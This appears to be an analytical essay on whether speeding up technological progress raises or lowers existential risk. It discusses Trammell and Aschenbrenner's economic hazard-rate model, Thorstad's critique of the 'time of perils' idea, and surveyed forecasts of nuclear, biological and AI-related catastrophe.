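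Changing the speed of progress doesn't affect the chance of lasting survival in the first three worlds, so someone who cares only about that can ignore them. For someone who counts expected years, all four worlds matter, but the fourth easily outweighs the others. Considering only the second and fourth, the leap is worthwhile on average if the fourth has a probability of more than about 1 in 1,100.

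This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the safe period ends a million years from now. If it ended 1,000 years from now instead, the leap would add only about 8 years in the fourth world, and the two worlds would have to be about equally likely for the leap to break even. MacAskill says he hates a more extreme argument of the same type, in which a tiny chance that value keeps growing exponentially for ever outweighs everything else and makes advances look very important. But he also says that anyone thinking about the far future has to decide which small probabilities to ignore. Someone who ignores the small chance of a very long future, and otherwise expects the danger to keep rising, has a reason to prefer slower progress.

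## Does danger fall as technology advances?

Faster progress can make lasting survival more likely only if safer levels of technology lie ahead. People who expect safer levels often cite the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that some civilizations invent powerful technology and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. In the usual form of the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk stays high for a few centuries and then drops permanently to a low level.

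### Why high risk now does not imply low risk later

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis lacks good support. People who believe the risk is high usually point to the unprecedented destructive power of new technologies. But future technology will probably be far more powerful than ours, so the same reasoning suggests the danger will grow, and anyone who expects it to fall needs a separate reason.

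Thorstad mainly asks how valuable it is to reduce existential risk, and the answer depends heavily on how long the time of perils lasts and how far the risk then falls. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century and someone can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent a century, the cut is worth about 16 extra centuries of human life. That value falls to 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and to 1.6 if it lasts two but drops only to 1 percent. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it on each day of a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving and good reason to spend money on safety, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

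Trammell and Aschenbrenner need cumulative risk to be finite, which is a different condition from Thorstad's. A risk that dropped to 0.1 percent a century and stayed there forever would satisfy Thorstad, but cumulative risk would still be infinite. A hazard rate that faded over a thousand years might give a finite total, but it would fall too slowly for much of what Thorstad's opponents want to claim.

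Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting danger to fall are weak. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how this would make it safe. Thorstad takes political unity as an example. Several countries each hold at least 5 percent of the world's people, so merging all countries into one would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. This would help, but far less than the hypothesis requires. Governments could also become more patient, for instance by appointing commissioners for future generations, though voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

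Others hope that people will settle other planets, which would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But natural dangers make up very little of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, which is 1 in 6 for this century. An AI able to take over the earth could probably also take over a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another's disasters, but building them would take millennia.

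Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the time of perils, for example by giving control of civilization to a single entity that can manage the other risks. This is a large omission because some of the people who worry most about AI also expect it to end that period if it goes well.

### A government that buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect danger to fall, which is that richer societies can afford more safety and have more to lose. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve. Pollution rises as a poor country industrializes, then falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. In an existential risk Kuznets curve, the hazard rate likewise rises and then falls. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils.

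In the model, the technology level A is also the most that society could consume. A government, which economists call a planner, chooses the share x that people actually consume:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = d × A^α × x^β

Here d is a constant. If x is 1, society does nothing for safety. A lower x can represent a ban on a dangerous production method or spending on something like pandemic detection. Each 1 percent rise in technology raises the hazard rate by α percent at a given x, and each 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume α is above zero, so technology never makes the world safer by itself, and any gain in safety has to come from policy.

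The planner wants to maximize total expected welfare, counting later years for less. To decide whether to give up another 1 percent of consumption, the planner compares the welfare lost now with the value of the lower risk. The welfare lost is proportional to C^(1 − γ), where C is consumption and γ is again the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. The value of the lower risk is proportional to β × hazard rate × V, where V is the expected value of civilization's future. The planner keeps cutting consumption until the two are equal:

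C^(1 − γ) = β × hazard rate × V.

In a poor society with primitive technology, the left side is larger even before the planner lowers x from 1. People badly need what they produce, there is little danger to remove, and the future is worth less because it will be poorer for a long time. So x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As A grows, all three conditions change, and eventually it becomes worth lowering x to reduce the danger.

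Whether the planner then buys enough of it depends on γ. At γ = 1, an extra 1 percent of consumption adds the same welfare for a rich person as for a poor one. Above 1, it adds less for the rich person. Rearranging the planner's condition shows why this matters:

hazard rate = C^(1 − γ) / (β × V).

If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks as consumption grows, while V levels off because the value of a year of consumption has an upper limit. The hazard rate therefore falls by a steady percentage a year in the long run, and cumulative risk is finite. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as the numerator, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is too slow for cumulative risk to be finite. In this model, lasting survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1.

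A value just above 1 isn't much better than one below it. Suppose the hazard rate peaks at 0.18 percent a year and then falls at the model's long-run rate, with technology growing by 2 percent a year, α = 1 and β = 2.

| γ | Time for the hazard rate to halve | Chance of surviving for good, from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | falls too slowly, or never | 0 |
| 1.1 | 730 years | 15% |
| 1.25 | 310 years | 44% |
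| 1.5 | 170 years | 64% |
| 2 | 100 years | 76% |
| 3 | 70 years | 84% |

The result also requires β to be larger than α, which means that a society could hold the hazard rate steady and still get richer. If β is smaller, safety eventually requires more resources than growth provides, and the only way to avoid catastrophe is to let consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

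### The simulated path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this model in the December 2024 version of their paper. They set the discount rate and the growth rate of technology both at 2 percent a year, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. The simulation begins in 1949, and its 75th year represents the present, when the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year.

In 1949, the benefit of the first bit of safety spending was only about 3 percent of its cost. It is about 45 percent today and will reach 100 percent in about 25 years in the model. At that point the hazard rate peaks and the planner starts to give up consumption for safety. The table's figures are calculated from the model's formulas.

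| Years from today | Possible consumption (today = 1) | Share given up for safety | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 61% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 89% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 400 | 97% | 14 | 0.05% |
| 500 | 22,000 | 99.7% | 66 | 0.02% |

The chance of surviving for good, starting today, is about 65 percent. The ten-year leap ahead described earlier raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

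The hazard rate rises quite fast but falls very slowly. It takes about 130 years to return to today's level, and more than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. The chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years is about 14 percent, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, and the risk takes more than 1,200 years to fall to 0.1 percent per century. This time of perils fades over a millennium, which gives little reason to hope for safety within a few generations.

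In the simulation, the planner gives up 61 percent of what society could consume a century from now. By comparison, the United States devoted about 40 percent of its output to the military at the height of the Second World War, and only for a few years. But people in the simulation would still consume almost three times as much as they do today, and they would keep getting richer, so they might find a strict safety policy easier to accept than a 61 percent sacrifice sounds.

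At a 2 percent discount rate, the planner values welfare a century from now about an eighth as much as welfare today. A more patient government would face less danger. In the long run of the simulation, cutting the discount rate by a hundredth lowers the hazard rate about four times as much as raising the technology level by a hundredth. So even within this model, persuading governments to care more about the future looks like a serious alternative to speeding up technology.

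Survival still requires continued growth. If technology grew as a power of time instead of by a steady percentage, survival would be possible with these values only if technology grew faster than t^5. A society whose technology improved by the same absolute amount every year would eventually suffer a catastrophe, even with the best policy.

### Which numbers rest on evidence

The discount rate, the growth rate and γ are central estimates from macroeconomics. Economists have estimated γ from how people save, work and invest, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies to support a value above 1. The starting technology level also has some basis in data, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose it so that a year of life today is worth four times a year's consumption, roughly in line with an estimate of five for the United States in 2019.

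The evidence for γ comes from people at present levels of wealth, though. The simulation applies the same value to people 66 times as rich, and cumulative risk depends on whether it holds for them too. It might not, if people that rich find new and expensive things to want.

The present hazard rate is much less certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took 0.1 percent from the Stern Review, a 2007 British government report on the economics of climate change, which had assumed that rate to discount the future. They picked α, β and the constant d to match it, to put the peak about a hundred years after 1949, and to make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph. The date of the peak is therefore an input, and the simulation is not a forecast that danger will start to fall around 2050.

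One estimate bears on β. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade on well-chosen measures would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to at most 1.75 percent. This would remove at least a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would have to be at least 87, rather than 2, to match these figures. They use this only to argue that safety measures have diminishing returns, since the cheapest ones presumably come first, and they warn that it doesn't show β is constant.

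If β were 87 today, the benefit of giving up a little consumption in the simulation would be about twenty times its cost, so a good planner would have started doing so long ago. In the long run, the hazard rate would fall by almost 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent. The estimate suggests that policy could do more to reduce the hazard rate and that governments are doing too little.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also try other formulas for the hazard rate. One treats safety as a set of independent safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent a given disaster. With the same γ and growth rate, the hazard rate then eventually falls by 1 percent a year, and the planner gives up consumption more gradually. Another formula makes the first safety measures extremely effective, so spending on safety begins early and grows while the hazard rate is still rising. This fits the past century better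 than a sudden start in 2050 would. The hazard rate follows an upside-down U in both versions, but both still assume a single planner who chooses the best policy.

### What good policy does to step risk

The same planner can also make haste less dangerous. Without policy, acceleration raises the total risk from steps if the speed exponent ζ is above 1. With the best policy, the threshold rises to

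1 + β / (γ − 1),

which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5.

When progress is faster and more dangerous, the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The table shows what happens if society briefly doubles its rate of progress while the planner is already making this trade.

| ζ | Hazard rate if policy stays the same | Extra cut in consumption | Hazard rate after the cut | Risk of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
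| 1 | × 2 | 24% | × 1.15 | × 0.57 |
| 2 | × 4 | 43% | × 1.32 | × 0.66 |
| 3 | × 8 | 56% | × 1.52 | × 0.76 |
| 5 | × 32 | 75% | × 2 | × 1 |
| 6 | × 64 | 81% | × 2.30 | × 1.15 |

At an exponent of 2, doubling the speed of technological progress would double the risk of the stretch if the government did nothing. With the best policy, the faster progress lowers the risk by a third, but people have to give up 43 percent of the consumption they would otherwise have had. A government that promotes faster growth seems unlikely to ask for that.

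The threshold of 5 applies only once the planner has begun to give up consumption. Before then, a period that includes the next 25 years in the simulation, the threshold is still 1. The simulation's values of α and β also can't simply carry over, because survival now requires β to be larger than α + ζ. With α at 1 and β at 2, any ζ of 1 or more makes catastrophe certain in the long run. An exponent close to 5 allows survival only if α is well below zero, meaning later inventions are much less dangerous than earlier ones at the same speed and with the same policy.

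The high threshold also depends on safeguards that protect against every experiment at once, like the wastewater monitoring mentioned earlier. If each laboratory needs its own equipment instead, doubling the number of experiments a year doubles the yearly spending required. People would find this harder to bear than the same total spread over more years, so the planner would protect each experiment less well. Faster progress would then raise the total risk even at an exponent of 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other plausible models may not favor acceleration.

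### Rival governments

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes a more basic objection that Shulman made to Aschenbrenner's earlier model. In that model, as in the newer one, the whole world decides together how much danger to accept in return for consumption. But governments also accept danger because they fear being conquered, and that fear does not go away when their people become rich.

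Nuclear weapons illustrate the objection. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up much consumption to build their arsenals, which made the world more dangerous, whereas in the planner model a society that consumes less is always safer. A wealthier government may value its citizens' lives more highly and therefore spend more on weapons.

Even without hostility between them, separate governments spend too little on safety. Thorstad notes that safety from existential risk is a global public good. Every country benefits from it whoever pays, so each would prefer to leave the work to others. Suppose ten equal countries each choose their own policy, and a sacrifice by one lowers the world's hazard rate by a tenth as much as the same sacrifice by all ten. With the simulation's other values unchanged, safety spending begins about 80 years later than under a single planner. The hazard rate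 peaks at about 0.9 percent a year, five times as high as under a single planner, and the chance of surviving for good falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent.

Yet the hazard rate in this example still falls by 0.4 percent a year in the long run, because each country becomes more willing to pay for safety as it gets richer. Cumulative risk is finite and a ten-year leap still reduces it, so even very bad policy doesn't necessarily reverse the case for faster progress. But the leap raises the chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points, because bad policy has already removed most of that chance.

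Whether policy gets worse as technology advances matters more. Suppose progress also gives a growing number of independent actors the power to cause a catastrophe. In the ten-country example, each 1 percent rise in that number raises the hazard rate by about 0.8 percent in the long run. If the number grows by more than 0.5 percent a year, doubling about every 140 years, the hazard rate never falls and survival becomes impossible. That growth rate is quite slow by historical standards. The planner's success in the original simulation therefore depends on keeping control over who can use dangerous technology.

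*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft with two models of competing AI developers, partly answers the worry about rivalry. In one model, racing makes the competitors richer until they are rich enough to stop, though the outcome is still often worse than it needs to be. In the other, teams may invest less in safety than a planner would, but trust between them and a large lead for the team in front both improve the result. This answer works best for companies that race for profit. If competitors race because each fears what the other would do with the technology, getting richer gives them much less reason to stop.

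### Governments that do too little

Thorstad points out that people are bad at thinking about unlikely disasters and that short election cycles reward quick results, which may explain why governments do as little as Shulman and Thornley say they do. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of growth and existential risk from advanced AI, Growiec (2025) also concludes that the world needs stronger safeguards.

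Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not dispute that policy is poor. Their argument assumes only that governments will eventually weigh consumption against safety reasonably well. If a government sets poor policy for the next fifty years but then follows the best policy, the hazard rate still falls afterwards, and faster growth makes that fall come sooner.

However, if the simulated planner did nothing for fifty years after safety became worth paying for, the hazard rate would rise to almost 0.5 percent a year. Cumulative risk over those fifty years would be about 0.15, compared with about 0.08 under the best policy. That difference is roughly six times the reduction in risk from a ten-year leap. Someone who can bring good policy forward by even a few years should probably do that first.

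The reply is also hard to test, because if a government has not yet responded to a danger, anyone can say it will once it is richer. The prediction is useful only if it includes a date or a level of income, and the simulation's date comes from the choice of parameters.

### From consumption to technology

Some of Thorstad's criticism concerns the model in Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper, where workers and researchers divide their time between a consumption sector and a safety sector. The hazard rate is

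constant × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety goods, and ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the danger. As people get richer, they move labor and research into safety, and the hazard rate eventually falls. Even there, the fall is not guaranteed. If ε is large enough and research runs into rapidly diminishing returns, catastrophe may be impossible to avoid.

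Thorstad objects that consumption is the wrong cause of risk. It drives climate change, because people burn fuel to make and use goods. But most people who consider existential risk high worry about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as knowledge advances, whether or not anyone consumes more. In the 2020 model, technology also helps produce safety, so replacing consumption with technology in the formula might change the results.

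He also doubts that moving people and money into safety is always enough. With present technology, no amount of extra labor can stop a large asteroid. Somebody would have to invent a way to deflect it, and Ord thinks deflection research may be a bad idea because the same methods could send an asteroid towards the earth.

The newer model meets the first of these objections because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe it is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They also dropped the two research sectors. The 2020 model described what happens when population growth speeds up research, while the newer one takes the path of technology as given and describes what happens when society moves along it faster.

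The second objection still applies. Substituting x = C/A into the newer formula gives

hazard rate = d × A^(α − β) × C^β.

With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology while holding consumption constant halves the hazard rate. This result follows from the assumption that society can always turn extra wealth into enough safety, whatever the danger, rather than from any particular invention in the model. The assumption may be right for pandemics, where money buys ventilation, vaccines and disease monitoring. It is much less obvious for an AI that nobody knows how to control, because controlling it may require a new idea, and the only effective sacrifice may be not to build it.

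The planner can use bans, which the model represents as a low x. But the formula then implies that bans become effective enough, quickly enough, to outweigh every danger that progress makes possible. Someone who expects dangerous inventions to become cheaper and easier to hide would probably put β below α for those inventions, in which case no planner can save the society while it keeps growing.

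### What evidence would help

Even if we had a record of the hazard rate so far, it would not settle much, because Thorstad's reasoning and the Kuznets curve both imply that the danger has risen since 1949. In the simulation, it keeps rising for another 25 years.

Spending on safety should show a difference sooner, particularly in the version of the model where that spending begins early. If richer societies spend a growing share of their income on preventing disasters, that supports the economic argument. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* says that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with data. It cites this as a reason to consider prioritizing safety over faster growth, which is nearly the opposite of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's practical advice.

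Spending specifically on reducing existential risk has grown from zero. Three centuries ago, people hardly had the concept of a human-made existential catastrophe. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing such risks in 2020, or less than one part in 500,000 of its consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out measures that also protect against smaller disasters and what people forgo because of regulation. A useful study would count both and check whether the total grows faster than income.

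Researchers could also look for evidence on whether β is larger than α. Industrial accidents and air crashes are common enough to measure, so they could estimate how much it costs to hold each danger at a fixed level as technology advances, and whether that cost grows more slowly than the economy. Slower growth would be encouraging, although nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe the way engineers learn from crashes.

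The spread of dangerous abilities may be the most informative thing to track, and it is easier to observe than a hazard rate. A survey could count how many laboratories could make a pandemic pathogen ten years ago and how many can now. If each laboratory makes its own decisions, a rise of just over 5 percent in a decade would exceed the limit in the ten-country example.

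## How dangerous is it to stay where we are?

The lower the current state risk, the weaker the case for hurrying towards safer technology, even if such technology lies ahead. Estimates of that risk differ by a factor of several hundred.

### What the fossil record rules out

Natural dangers have by far the longest record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−200,000μ), so a high rate makes our record very unlikely. They looked for the rate at which the record becomes ten times less likely than it would be with almost no risk:

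e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, which gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year.

Under a stricter standard, where the record has to be a million times less likely, the bound is 1 in 14,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a figure of 1 in 870,000, which uses the looser standard and the two million years since the genus *Homo* emerged.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the bounds rise by less than a factor of two when they allow for the fact that only a species with a long past could be around to do the calculation. This assumes that the ability to do science arises by chance, and it holds even if that normally takes billions of years. Where extinction is likely, the lucky species that survive long enough to do science got there unusually early, so their past is short too. Our survival record becomes uninformative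 only if science takes an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to arise, which they find implausible. As a rough check, the highest extinction rate they cite from fossils of other mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species, slightly above the tightest bound and well below the other two.

The same method sets only weak limits on the risk from human-made dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the looser standard rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3 percent. For a technology that is ten years old, it rules out only a yearly risk above about 20 percent.

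Stern's assumption of 0.1 percent a year lies inside this wide gap, so no record of past disasters supports or refutes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's estimate that a ten-year leap raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points depends on this assumption.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Most of the recent surveys cover events much smaller than extinction. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year.

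Estimates for nuclear war of any size are higher. *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the typical range at 0.25 to 2.5 percent a year. According to NDTV, the physicist David Gross estimates 2 percent and warns of an existential catastrophe within roughly 35 years. At 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war falls to half after about 34 years, but his warning follows only if any nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 0.005 to 1 percent for the existential risk from nuclear war over a hundred years, and its own guess is 0.01 percent. That is about one in a million a year, close to the tightest natural bound.

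The gap is so large because extinction is hard to cause. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. But even a small chance of extinction can matter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the yearly risk of natural extinction.

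Kennedy's guess also shows that a yearly average can hide large risks from single crises. A one in three chance of war in one crisis adds as much to cumulative nuclear risk as 160 years at 0.25 percent a year. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) reports that in 2022, American agencies saw a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Much of the state risk from nuclear weapons may come from a few such episodes, and their number depends more on politics than on technology.

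For engineered pathogens, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Those abilities were hypothetical in the survey, but models have improved much since, so the higher figure may now be more relevant. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by a single person, using past cases and expert judgment. It finds a similar increase in yearly risk, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, if AI makes many more science students able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza.

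A forecasting tournament in 2022 asked about a much deadlier event, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people. The experts' answers imply a risk of about 0.18 percent a year up to 2030, and the superforecasters' about 0.04 percent. The panels and dates differ, but it is odd that experts gave an event 800 times as deadly more than half the probability of the smaller one. They may think an engineered epidemic is likely to become enormous once it starts, or people may just find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

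### The cost of standing still

The table converts these rates into the chance that the event happens at least once while the world stays at its present level of technology, assuming each rate stays constant.

| Event | Per year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, tightest bound | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Extinction, Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
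| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million, experts | 0.25% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| Engineered pathogen kills 1% of humanity, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogen kills 1% of humanity, experts | 0.18% | 1.8% | 16% | 83% |

The first two rows describe the loss that matters for lasting survival, and they give very different values for a ten-year leap. If the present hazard rate were as low as the natural bound, and the chance of surviving later dangers were still about 65 percent, the leap would raise the chance of lasting survival by less than a thousandth of a percentage point instead of 0.7 points. Almost any other effect of the leap, good or bad, would then matter more.

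The other rows give good reason to dislike standing still for a thousand years, but they don't measure existential risk, because humanity could suffer several of these disasters and recover from each. They also rest on the assumption that if technology were frozen, policies would be too. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the nuclear risk. None of the six requires a higher general level of technology, though the experts gave the network only a 15 percent chance of adoption.

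### One total, opposite advice

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years from each of these causes:

| Cause | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
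| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | about 1 in 6 |

These are personal judgments based on a reading of the evidence, and Ord expects them to be right only to within a factor of about three. The total averages 0.18 percent a year, almost twice Stern's rate. In Ord's estimate, most of this danger comes from technology that did not exist in 2020, so the total overstates the risk of standing still. The nuclear, environmental and natural dangers total about 0.3 percent a century. A world that faced only these would have about a 3 percent chance of catastrophe in a thousand years, compared with 84 percent if the risk were 1 in 6 every century.

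If society moves through the technology Ord expected over the century at half the pace he expected, state risk doubles, and step risk halves if its speed exponent is 2. At double the pace, both effects reverse. The effect on total risk depends on which of Ord's causes are state risks.

| Causes counted as state risk | Share of total | Catastrophe at half pace | At expected pace | At double pace |
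|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, environmental and natural | 2% | 9.2% | 16.7% | 30.2% |
| The same, plus engineered pandemics | 19% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Everything except AI | 46% | 19.5% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| Everything | 100% | 30.6% | 16.7% | 8.7% |

Four people who all accept Ord's 1 in 6 could therefore disagree about speed. In the first two rows, society should slow down. In the third, the expected pace is about right, and in the last, society should speed up. If the exponent were 1, halving the pace would raise the total in every row, though by only about 2 percent in the first.

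AI is especially hard to classify because its classification changes as new systems arrive. In 2020, nearly all the danger from AI lay in steps not yet taken, but some now comes from systems that people use every day. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health named nuclear war and the misuse of AI as the only two of its 17 threats that could cause extinction this century. Misuse can continue for as long as a dangerous system is available, so it is at least partly a state risk.

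The ranking of causes isn't settled either. Ord considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament thought biological dangers less likely than nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. If they are right, the advice depends much less on whether we count engineered pandemics as a risk of current technology or of future technology.

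### Clancy's estimate of what science is worth

A low hazard rate weakens the argument that faster progress helps us survive, but faster progress has other benefits. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the health and income that science brings against the danger of engineered pandemics by comparing a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year.

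The danger begins when science reaches the point where small groups can engineer deadly viruses. From then on, everyone faces an extra yearly chance, d, of dying in a biological disaster. The pause delays this period by a year, but it also delays every benefit of science. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 percent in all later years, which makes a lifetime about 0.125 percent better. It also lengthens life by about 0.26 percent. (This credits science with 56 percent of the recent rise in life expectancy.)

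In the simplest version, a parent cares equally about a child and a grandchild. One more year of danger threatens both lives, at a cost of 2d, while only the grandchild is born late enough to benefit. The parent is indifferent when

2d = 0.125% + 0.26%, so d is about 0.2 percent a year.

In Clancy's preferred model, which covers the whole population and gives less weight to years that are hard to predict, the break-even value of d is 0.12 percent. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply a d of only 0.002 to 0.04 percent. So if extinction is impossible, the benefits of science outweigh its dangers even under the more pessimistic forecasts.

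Once extinction is included, the answer depends on whether one believes the experts or the superforecasters, and Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts of yearly mortality are about 20 times the superforecasters', and their forecasts of yearly extinction risk about 140 times. In one version of the model, accelerating science is a mistake under the experts' forecasts for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for acceleration to be a mistake.

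It is not obvious whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters more. The tournament had them debate in mixed groups, and rewarded them for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030 and sometimes for predicting one another's answers. The two groups' forecasts still ended far apart. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, where they soon learned whether they were right. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, and only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity.

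In Clancy's baseline model, faster science starts the dangerous period a year early and never ends it, so acceleration adds a year of danger. This difference from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model largely decides the result. If science also ends the period, faster science may shorten it, which Clancy accepts could be a reason to accelerate. The tournament gives this idea a little support. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of a large engineered pandemic rises from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.35 percent between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.05 percent. But these changes are smaller than the disagreement among the experts, and because the forecasts are for dates, they don't show whether faster science would bring the fall forward.

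### The silence of the universe

Another argument that the present is more dangerous than it looks comes from astronomy. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei used it against Bostrom's judgment that waiting before advanced AI arrives carries little state risk.

Astronomers can detect around ten billion trillion stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of a civilization spreading through space. Somewhere between the formation of a star and such a civilization, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past, known as the Great Filter. If the filter lies ahead of us, we probably won't get past it either. The filter is unlikely to be an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads across the universe, because that AI would be as visible as a spreading civilization. A filter ahead of us therefore suggests dangers that strike before advanced AI, possibly ones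 nobody has thought of.

Readers replied that the filter may well be behind us. The origin of life or of the first cells could be extraordinarily rare, in which case the silence is no evidence about our future. One added that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which is a reason to place the filter in the past. AI could also wipe out a civilization without colonizing space afterward.

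The numbers support the second reply. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year stops only 18 percent of civilizations over 200 years. To stop all but one in a million in that time, the rate would have to be about 7 percent a year, and our chance of lasting 81 years at that rate would be about 1 in 270. A filter could still start later, but we couldn't use it to measure the danger of standing still today. A filter that stops nearly every civilization must also stop ones that advance quickly, so it would be strange to conclude that advancing quickly would get us past it.

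### Measurements that would narrow the range

A better estimate of what would follow a nuclear war would help more than a better forecast of whether one will happen. Estimates of existential risk range from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200, while experts and superforecasters differ by only a factor of five on the chance of 10 million deaths. Researchers can study how much soot burning cities would produce, how far harvests would fall and which regions could still feed themselves.

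Near misses offer some evidence on the chance of nuclear war. The Lancet Commission counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, about one every three years. If one close call in a hundred leads to war, the yearly risk is 0.33 percent, and if one in a thousand does, it is 0.03 percent. Historians with access to military records could judge how many more safeguards would have had to fail in each case for war to start. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that measured how closely skilled forecasters and subject experts agree, which gives some sense of the uncertainty. Agreement would not show that their forecasts are accurate, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945 to check them against.

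Biological risk is easier to study by experiment. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much AI language models improve people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Their estimates moved noticeably closer together once they had also seen one another's forecasts. They expected an outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill.

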